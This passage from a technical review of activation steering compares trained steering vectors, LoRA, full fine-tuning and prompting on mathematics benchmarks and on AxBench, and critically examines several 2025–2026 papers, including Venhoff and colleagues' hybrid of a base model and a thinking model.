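Here m is the MLP's intermediate activation, the matrix A reduces it to four numbers, and B turns those into a residual-stream vector. Unlike a steering vector, this vector varies from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, m has 14,336 entries and the residual stream has 4,096, so this LoRA trains 4 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 73,728 parameters per layer, 18 times as many as the steering vector.

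The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 questions from each benchmark, averaged over eight sampled answers per question. In each row, the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. The last column is the share of the full fine-tuning gain that the vectors recovered.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered by vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
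| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 80% |
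| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 92% |

The vectors fell 5 to 7 points short of full fine-tuning in five of the eight rows. Sinii and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other benchmark. Over all 16 comparisons, the vectors averaged 1.5 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.7 points above it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors beat full fine-tuning on MATH by 7 points. Sinii and colleagues attribute such cases to a regularizing effect of training so few parameters, but full fine-tuning may also have fallen short of its best possible result.

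They suggest that the vectors fall short because they can't vary from token to token. Evidence from image and video generators points to the number of parameters instead. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage over them on three models. On a fourth, the LoRA recovered 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning, while the vectors recovered 112%.

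The GSM8K scores are also in doubt because the models may have trained on test questions. The paper reports 8,790 training problems, but the standard training set has 7,473, and the training and test sets together have 8,792. The number may be a mistake, but if the models did train on test questions, the GSM8K scores for all three methods are too high. The MATH scores don't have this problem.

### The first word of the answer

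*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time to find out what each one does. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with random sampling and with greedy decoding.

| Condition | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
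|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

The missing score is probably a copying error in the paper, which gives identical figures and error margins for both decoding methods.

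A vector at the last layer can only change the scores of possible next tokens. In Qwen, the vector pointed most strongly towards the token "To", and on 1,000 training questions it raised the probability of "To" almost only at the first token of the answer.

A constant vector can have such a local effect because the model converts scores to probabilities exponentially. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the score of "To", which multiplies its odds by about 20. If "To" has a 10% chance of opening the answer, that chance rises to 69%. In the middle of a sentence, where the chance might be 0.01%, it rises only to 0.2%.

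Sinii and colleagues then started the untrained Qwen model's answers with the word "To", without using a vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with either decoding method, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This was over a third of the gain from full fine-tuning with sampling, and about half with greedy decoding. Much of COMPASS's gain may come from the same word, which it also promoted. An opening word had a similar effect on Gemma 2.

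In Llama, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first token, and the effect was weaker. Starting the answer with "Step" helped with both decoding methods. With greedy decoding, it worked better than the vector, which gained only 0.1 points. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens, whereas a prefix affects only the opening.

### What the other layers add

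A vector added at the second-to-last layer passes through one more layer, an attention step followed by an MLP, before the model chooses a token. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in that layer to find which part uses it. When the vector skipped the attention step, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. A new vector trained at the point between attention and the MLP did about as well as the original in Llama and slightly better in Qwen.

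Attention matters little because an attention head takes a weighted average of information from different positions, with weights aⱼ that sum to 1. If the same vector s is added to the information u at every position, the weights have no effect on it:

Σ aⱼ(uⱼ + s) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + s

The vector therefore reaches the MLP no matter which tokens the head attends to. In Qwen, it promoted words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution". It also promoted line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments. Sinii and colleagues think this may stop the model from ending its answer too early.

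The best single vectors were at middle layers, and nobody has yet explained how they work. They probably do more than promote an opening word. Their average effect on the final layer had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the last-layer vector, while the effects of vectors at other layers had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The direction also matters, since when Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors at right angles to the first at two middle layers of Qwen, each did worse than the one before.

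### How much new skill the vectors carry

A single word can't teach a model mathematics, so the part of the gain that "To" recovers came from ability the model already had. Some of the rest comes from making the model's choices less random. Full fine-tuning raised Llama's average by 14.7 points with sampling but only 6.9 points with greedy decoding, which removes that randomness without training.

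Instruction tuning appears to bring out much of the same ability. In the follow-up, vectors at all layers raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 12.0% to 36.4% on the same benchmarks. Its instruction-tuned version scored 35.8% without vectors and gained only 3.1 points from vectors trained for it. The base model's vectors raised the instruction-tuned model's score by 1.7 points without further training, so the two models respond to some of the same directions.

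Vectors can carry some new information, though less well than weight updates, so Sinii and colleagues' working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features is too strict. One vector made GPT-2 recite a sentence. In the image experiments, researchers taught an image generator to draw six fictional people it couldn't draw before, and vectors recovered between 68% and 83% of the gain in likeness from a LoRA. A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors recovered more. For these mathematics models, most of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from eliciting abilities the models already had, whether training changes the vectors or all the weights.

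### Hints, reinforcement learning and a steering vector

Some researchers add a hint, such as the first half of a reference solution, to the training prompt to help a model learn from questions it would otherwise always get wrong. The model then does worse when the hint is absent. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) replaces the hint with a steering vector at test time.

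Their method, ASH, has the model write four answers with the hint and four without it at each training step. It then trains one vector at the middle layer to make the hinted answers more likely, and the plain answers less likely, when the model sees only the question. For a pair of answers, the loss is

−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ))

Δ⁺ and Δ are the changes that the vector causes in the log-probabilities of the hinted and plain answers, σ is the sigmoid function, and β is 0.1. The loss is 0.69 for a vector with no effect and 0.13 for one that raises the hinted answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the plain answer's by 10. This step does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

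ASH then updates the model's weights on both sets of answers with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Like the method of Sinii and colleagues, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. ASH therefore uses the vector in addition to fine-tuning.

The table shows pass@8, the percentage of questions on which at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. Each mathematics score is an average over four competition benchmarks. LogiQA tests logical reasoning. Neither LogiQA nor LiveCodeBench was used in training.

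| Model | Mathematics, GRPO only | Mathematics, ASH without vector | Mathematics, ASH with vector | LogiQA, gain from vector | LiveCodeBench, without → with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.7 | 35.7 | 39.5 | +9.1 | 16.1 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 51.3 | 55.8 | +7.2 | 30.5 → 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.6 | +4.3 | 5.7 → 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.3 | 30.5 | 35.2 | +3.7 | 19.4 → 20.9 |

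The vector added about 4 to 5 points on mathematics and 1.5 to 3 on programming. On the training questions, it restored about half the accuracy the two Qwen models lost when the hint was removed. Training took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO alone.

The larger LogiQA gains are hard to interpret because each question has four options, so eight independent random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). A vector that made the model's answers more varied could therefore raise pass@8 without improving its reasoning. Le and colleagues report that their mathematics results also hold for single attempts, but they give only pass@8 for LogiQA and programming. They used one random seed for sampling and did not test a random vector.

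They also give an example in which steering made the models drift from the question, which asked for the smallest base in which the number written 777 is a fourth power. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right base, 18, but gave the number's value, 2,401, as its answer. The smaller model looked for a square instead of a fourth power.

### The line between steering and fine-tuning

As with ITI, a layer's bias can hold the vector, so when Sinii and colleagues train their vectors, they are in effect fine-tuning the model's biases. These vectors count as steering because they change activations by the same formula, but they take far more computation to make than extracted vectors. With 64 answers per question, one pass through GSM8K requires around half a million sampled answers, and a program has to check each one against a known solution. The training runs took between 2.5 and 120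 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. By contrast, Azizi and colleagues built their compression vector from 50 pairs of solutions. Vectors trained to imitate a thinking model don't need a reward, but they still need that model's text.

Training only a few parameters saves memory, but the model still has to generate all the answers. The vectors also need their own training settings. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), which compares vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning, uses a learning rate for the vectors that is 1,000 to 10,000 times the rate for full fine-tuning.

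Trained vectors show that useful directions exist, but not that a difference of means or an SAE will find them. Their gains also give a rough ceiling for methods that use less compute. With greedy decoding, the best of the 32 single-layer vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 5.1 points over the untrained model. Each vector was trained on correct answers and the best one was picked on the test benchmarks, both of which favor a high score. A vector extracted with less compute at one layer of that model is therefore unlikely to gain much more.

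## Steering a base model with the timing of its reasoning-trained version

Training a steering vector with reinforcement learning requires many graded answers. Guiding the steering with a model that has already been trained to reason takes less work. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) run a base model alongside its reasoning-trained version, the thinking model, and use the thinking model's activations to choose, token by token, which of a few vectors to add to the base model. On mathematics benchmarks, this hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models when the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, but 11% when it was trained to imitate a stronger model's answers.

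Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. However, the thinking model takes part in every test answer, so some of the hybrid's accuracy may come from it. The numbers also changed a great deal between the first preprint, posted in October 2025, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

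### Sorting reasoning sentences into kinds

The method starts by sorting the sentences in the thinking model's chains of thought by what they do, such as checking a result or planning a step. Venhoff and colleagues trained SAEs to find these categories instead of fixing them in advance. The SAEs have between 5 and 50 features instead of tens of thousands, and the final versions have 5 to 15. Each input x is the average activation over one sentence.

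Instead of penalizing feature activations, this type of SAE keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

In the preprint, K is 3. If five features have raw activations of 0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 2.0 and 0.4, the SAE keeps the three largest, and the sentence belongs to the second kind because the second feature has the highest activation. With so few features, each one has to cover a broad group of sentences.

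A language model then reads 200 sentences from each group and names the group. For one 14-billion-parameter model in the preprint, the five groups were numeric computation, conditional reasoning, restating the problem, recalling knowledge, and "metacognitive markers", which are remarks such as "Let me think".

Venhoff and colleagues checked the kinds in two ways. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 kinds matched a label that a person had written. They also retrained that model's SAE with five random seeds, and 93% of the features had a counterpart in the other runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This second check may be easy to pass. The preprint's appendix reports that the directions within a single SAE had similarities close to 1 with one another. If that is also true of the later SAEs, almost any two features would count as a match.

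### Training one vector for each kind

An SAE feature shows how the thinking model's activations vary, but adding it to the base model need not cause the corresponding behavior. Venhoff and colleagues therefore train new vectors inside the base model. They take texts that the thinking model has written, run them through the base model, and mark the positions where the two models predict different next tokens. The SAE assigns each of these positions to a kind k. Training then adjusts a vector v for each kind, along with a small network that sets the steering strength α, to minimize

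loss = −log p(y | h + αvₖ)

Here y is the token the thinking model wrote, h is the base model's activation about 37% of the way through its layers, and p is the probability the steered base model gives to y. If steering raises the probability of y from 5% to 50%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.69.

They train three sets of vectors for each pair of models and keep the set that closes the gap most on validation questions separate from the benchmarks, so this choice shouldn't inflate the benchmark scores.

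### Running the two models together

At each position in a new answer, both models predict the next token from the same text. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE encodes the thinking model's activation, its most active feature determines which vector to use, and the base model writes the next token with that vector added.

Suppose that, halfway through a solution, the base model would write "Therefore" next and the thinking model would write "Let". If the SAE classifies this position as planning, the method adds the planning vector to the base model's activation. The base model may then write "Let" or still write "Therefore". The vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the details of the plan.

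With the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steers only 5–12% of tokens. The two models agree on all the others.

### Gap recovered

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

One 7-billion-parameter base model scored 63.9% on MATH-500. Its thinking version, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 87.6%. The hybrid scored 75.7%, a gain of 11.8 points that closed half of the 23.7-point gap.

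Dividing by the gap makes models with different starting scores comparable, but it also magnifies sampling error. A score of 75.7% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is 8 points of gap recovered in this example. In the preprint, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 90.8% on GSM8K and its thinking version scored 94.2%. Because that gap is 3.4 points, the standard error on 500 questions would be about 40 points of gap recovered.

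The measure is misleading when the base model scores higher than the thinking model. The preprint's smallest base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 83.8% on GSM8K, while the hybrid and the thinking model both scored 80.8%. The formula gives 100%, although steering lowered the base model's score by 3 points. The preprint sensibly records 0% instead.

The size of the gap also depends on how well the prompt draws out the base model's ability. The base model and the hybrid get the same prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning but contains no worked examples. Xie found that eight worked examples tripled the GSM8K score of a base version of Gemma 2, so a better prompt might close part of this gap without steering. If a better prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter base model from 63.9% to 70% and left the hybrid at 75.7%, the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers would fall from 50% to 32%.

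### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

The ICML version covers nine pairs of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Four of the thinking models are from Open-Reasoner-Zero, four are DeepSeek models distilled from R1's answers, and one is QwQ-32B, which was trained first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

On average over GSM8K, MATH-500 and a further set of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four reinforcement-trained models. For the distilled models, recovery rose with size, from essentially nothing at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters to about 15–20% at 14 and 32 billion. QwQ-32B recovered about 20%. At 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the two sizes that can be compared directly, the reinforcement-trained model recovered substantially more than the distilled one.

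The 11% average for distilled models seems slightly too high. Two of the models are near zero and two are at 15–20%, so their average is below 10%. It reaches about 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. Either figure is far below the 76% average for reinforcement-trained models, but that average also depends on how QwQ-32B is classified. An earlier abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counted five reinforcement-trained models and four distilled ones. Adding QwQ-32B's 20% to the four reinforcement-trained models would lower their average to about 65%.

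Venhoff and colleagues attribute the contrast to the vectors, because the two types of thinking model are about equally accurate at similar sizes and the SAEs sort their sentences equally well. The training loss supports this. Vectors trained on reinforcement-trained models reached a much lower loss on held-out text than those trained on distilled models, so they were better at making the base model write what the thinking model would have written. On this account, reinforcement learning reuses behaviors that the base model already has, while distillation adds behaviors from the teacher.

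The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the training method from that of the particular models, because all four reinforcement-trained models come from one project and all four distilled models have the same teacher, R1. R1's habit of thinking aloud in the first person ("Okay, so I have this problem...") may be harder for a base model to keep up when it is steered only at scattered tokens. In that case, part of the difference would be in writing style, not reasoning skill.

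### How the headline changed

According to the preprint's abstract, the hybrid recovered "up to 91%" of the gap while steering 12% of tokens. The 91% was the best result, from QwQ-32B on MATH-500. The table shows the preprint's MATH-500 results in percent. The last column gives the gap recovered for the same model pairs in the ICML version, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Tokens steered | Gap recovered, preprint | Gap recovered, ICML |
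|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 18 | about 0 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 4 | about 0 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 8.5 | 58 | 15–20 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 57 | 15–20 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 12.0 | 91 | about 20 |

The last two columns cover different benchmarks, but this difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 91% to 20%. In the preprint, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model had done even better on GSM8K, at 82%.

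The conclusions changed along with the numbers. The preprint classified QwQ-32B as trained with reinforcement learning and suggested that distillation, too, may mainly teach small models when to use their skills. The ICML version reclassifies QwQ-32B as mixed, bases its argument about reinforcement learning on the four new Open-Reasoner-Zero models, and concludes that distillation works differently from reinforcement learning.

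One change in the method probably explains some of the fall. In the preprint, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at each position, and also several ranges of earlier tokens to steer. The thinking model then chose among the resulting tokens, taking the one that it found most probable. In the ICML version, a trained network sets the strength. The preprint shows how much the choice was worth, because it reports the three smaller models with both a short and a long list of options:

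| Thinking model | Base | Hybrid, 6 options | Hybrid, 50 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2 | 64.8 | 68.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 27.8 | 22.4 | 29.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 59 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The two smallest hybrids did worse than the unsteered base model with six options and slightly better with 50. The longer list also included gentler steering strengths, which may have helped, but 50 candidate tokens also give the thinking model many chances to find the one it would have written itself.

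### Controls

The preprint tested the QwQ-32B pair on MATH-500 with parts of the method removed or replaced by random choices. Its hybrid used a vector for each kind and one general vector that was active whichever kind the SAE selected.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 0 |
| General vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2 | 60 |
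| General vector and vectors for randomly chosen kinds | 77.8 | 63 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4 | 100 |

Matching the vector to the kind of step scored 6.6 points higher than choosing the kind at random. That is 33 questions, or between two and three standard errors, so the kinds seem to matter. The general vector accounts for almost two-thirds of the gain, though. Venhoff and colleagues compared 500 pairs of answers with and without it. Without it, the base model tended to write a bare numbered outline. With it, the model tended to restate the problem, explain its steps and check intermediate results. These are changes in how a solution is written, and a more detailed prompt might produce similar ones.

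The random-kind control tests whether it matters which vector the base model receives. It provides little evidence for or against the claim in the paper's title that thinking models learn *when*. Testing that claim would require adding the correct vectors at random positions and measuring how much accuracy drops.

With the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the hybrid mostly used two vectors, one for restating the problem and one for metacognitive markers. Together they accounted for 97% of the steered tokens on GSM8K and 96% on MATH-500. The vector for numeric computation accounted for only 2% on GSM8K. The hybrid recovered 58% of the gap on MATH-500, mostly by steering the base model towards framing the problem and thinking aloud.

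### An independent attempt to reproduce the preprint

Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*, retrained the vectors for the preprint's smallest pair and tested the hybrid on 500 GSM8K questions. The hybrid scored 59.4%, 19 points below the base model's 78.4%. In the preprint, the hybrid scored 3 points below the base model.

The two experiments marked answers differently. The preprint's code uses a language model as judge by default, but Nasvytis couldn't afford that and extracted the final number automatically. In a trial on ten questions, this procedure had rejected correct hybrid answers because of their format. A more lenient version raised all three models' scores but left the hybrid last. Nasvytis doesn't rule out a bug, and the preprint also found no benefit for this pair, so we can learn little from the attempt about the larger models. Still,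 a user who follows the published code may end up with a worse model than the one they started with.

### Existing skill or borrowed answers

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hybrid can't succeed by reproducing memorized answers, because it has only 5 to 15 vectors, each the same for every question. A vector for calculation doesn't contain the result of 17 × 24, so the base model has to work that out. This is a good argument that the vectors themselves don't hold the answers.

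The hybrid also receives information while it is running. The thinking model processes the same question and, at each token, indicates whether the base model is about to write something different from what it would write. If the base model is about to make an arithmetic slip, the disagreement marks where, and any push that changes the token has some chance of correcting it. The choice of vector can carry more information. In an answer with 100 steered tokens and 15 possible vectors, the choices could carry up to 100 × log₂ 15 ≈ 390 bits, whereas a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about 10. The hybrid surely uses only a fraction of that capacity for the answer, but the small number of vectors doesn't limit it much.

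If the thinking model wrote the token wherever the two models disagreed, and both always chose their most probable token, the result would be the thinking model's own answer, word for word, and the gap recovered would be 100% by construction. Training pushes the vectors towards those same tokens, so the gap recovered measures how closely a few vectors can imitate this substitution. A high value may mean only that the thinking model's choices were always close to the base model's own.

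*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) substitutes tokens at fewer positions. The reasoning model writes a single token where it disagrees strongly with the base model, and the base model then continues. For Qwen3-0.6B, the two models disagree markedly on about 8% of tokens, many of them planning words near the start of the answer. This procedure recovered much of the accuracy of a reasoning model of the same size, and in some settings exceeded it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites four other studies from that year as showing that substituting tokens at such positions recovers most of a reinforcement-trained model's accuracy. Explaining these results doesn't require a theory of reasoning skills, since the stronger model makes the difficult decisions.

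The substitution reading allows that the base model has most of the skill, because the base model still writes more than 90% of the tokens. The disagreement is about the remaining tokens, where Venhoff and colleagues hold that the thinking model only indicates which skill to use. On the substitution reading, deciding what to do next is a large part of the skill, and the base model can't do it alone. The hybrid experiment doesn't settle this, because the thinking model makes those decisions under both readings.

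The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning recovered at least about 80% of the gain from full training, using the same vectors at every token without a thinking model to time them. This is stronger evidence that the ability was already in the base model, but it also suggests that most of the gain doesn't require precise external timing. However, Ward, Lin and colleagues, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, built a backtracking vector from a base model's activations, and this vector made the reasoning-trained version backtrack but not the base model. So a base model can contain a direction related to a skill without being able to use it.

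Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) describes two camps. One takes falling pass@k scores after training as a sign that reinforcement learning narrows a model's choices without adding abilities, while the other reports new combinations of skills on synthetic tasks. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found both effects, depending on whether the model already had the component skills. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. GSM8K and MATH-500 are well within that limit for the larger models here, so tests on them are more likely to find that the skills already existed.

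A more basic limitation of the hybrid as a way to elicit ability is that it needs the thinking model, both to write the texts used to train the vectors and to run alongside the base model on every question. Anyone who can build the hybrid therefore already has a model that usually scores higher (87.6% against 75.7% in the 7-billion-parameter example). The method also can't be used to find out in advance what reasoning training would bring out of a new base model, because no thinking version exists yet to supply the timing.

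## AxBench and the comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Most steering papers test one method against a few baselines that its developers chose. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), from a group based mainly at Stanford University, compares twelve ways of controlling a language model on the same test. It found that prompting worked best and fine-tuning next best, while SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. The benchmark measures how well a method puts a chosen concept into a model's text. None of its steering tasks is scored for a correct answer, so its results are only indirect evidence about benchmark accuracy.

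Steering has done better in later papers. With better-chosen SAE features, it came close to one form of fine-tuning but not to prompting. Vectors designed to act more like a prompt beat prompting on some models.

### The concept-steering test

AxBench uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and steers each model at one of two layers. For each layer, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. A concept is a short description, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them replies that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept and half ordinary replies without it.

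To test a method, they gave the steered model ten everyday instructions per concept. A judge model then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a reply rated 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall. A vector therefore gets no credit for a reply that mentions bridges in every sentence but ignores the question.

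Steering methods also need a strength, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 for each concept. They picked the best one on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five, which kept the choice from inflating the result. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write a prompt calling for the concept and placed it before the instruction.

### The ranking

The table shows each method's steering score, from 0 to 2, averaged first over each model's two layers and then over all the layers. The last column shows how well each method detects a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LoReFT trains small edits to a model's activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

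| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | All layers | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
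| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Component of paired differences | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Component of positive examples | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Probe weights | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

If every reply scored either 0 or 1.5, prompting's average of 0.894 would mean that about 60% of its replies succeeded, and the average for SAE features would mean that 11% did.

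Wu and colleagues class LoReFT, the runner-up, as fine-tuning, but it changes the model's activations rather than its weights, so under a broad definition it is a steering method. The simpler method of adding one extracted vector at every token did badly.

Directions that detect a concept well do not necessarily steer a model toward it. In AxBench, probe weights detected concepts almost perfectly but barely steered. Using the training data to pick the SAE feature that best detects each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. COMPASS found the same gap between detection and steering in mathematics.

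Some of the low scores are due more to how Wu and colleagues set up a method than to what it can do. The trained vector in the last row had a fixed strength of 1 during training. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), Bao, Li and colleagues trained the strength together with the direction, and the score for the same kind of vector rose from 0.072 to 0.736 at layer 10 of the 2B model. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the automatic labels for SAE features often describe single tokens and miss broader meanings, which partly explains why the features scored poorly.

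### What the ranking implies for accuracy

AxBench favors prompting in a way that accuracy benchmarks don't, because a prompt can name the target concept exactly ("mention the Golden Gate Bridge") and instruction-tuned models are trained to follow such requests. On a mathematics problem, a prompt can't name the ability that the model lacks. Asking for step-by-step working comes closest, but that describes a procedure and not the right answer. A steering vector that is worse than a prompt at inserting concepts could therefore still improve mathematics accuracy in ways that prompts don't.

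In direct comparisons of accuracy, prompts beat steering on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B and on GSM8K with most models, but steering beat a chain-of-thought prompt on syllogisms.

In AxBench, every method's score for following the instruction fell as Wu and colleagues raised the steering strength. A vector strong enough to change the text reliably also makes the model worse at its task, which matters for any benchmark.

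### Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output

The first reply to AxBench, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025), argues that people pick the wrong features because they look at which texts activate a feature instead of how the feature affects the next token. In one example, amplifying a feature that responds to the word "primary" had no effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" over and over at high strength. Amplifying a different feature, which responds to other text but promotes the word "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

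They measure a feature's influence in three steps. First, they convert the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens, which are the words the feature should promote. They then amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

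P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. If amplification makes the feature's best token the model's first choice, with a probability of 0.4, and that probability was negligible before, the score is about 0.4. If the token still ranks low, its probability and the score are both close to zero.

On Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average AxBench score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored 1.075 and 1.072 at those layers, still about twice as high.

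They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered features with the original AxBench paper's scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered features already scored well above those, which they attribute to different test instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other compared with their own unfiltered runs. The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500. Filtering therefore identifies concepts for which an SAE feature steers well, but it doesn't supply a feature for the rest.

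In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, gave the features new labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and measured how often each SAE feature is active in each post. A feature gets a tag such as "baseball" if its activity picks out the posts with that tag. Their matching score is

F = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, w is about 53 for a tag on 5% of posts, so one false positive counts as much as 53 false negatives. They then applied the output score from Arad and colleagues and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum.

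Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to the LoRA scores in AxBench and equaled them on several forums. The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still scored higher, and Jørgensen and Hansen call the features "still not fully competitive with prompting". The comparison with LoRA is also biased toward the features, since the LoRA scores come from 500 sampled concepts, while the SAE scores come from tags selected because a feature matched them. Prompting, too, scored higher on these tags than on the sampled concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B.

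On concept ratings alone, the relabeled features almost caught up with prompting, so the rest of the gap must come from weaker instruction following and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model. In one of their examples, a model with an active alcohol feature correctly answered how to say "good evening" in French, then warned the user about excessive drinking.

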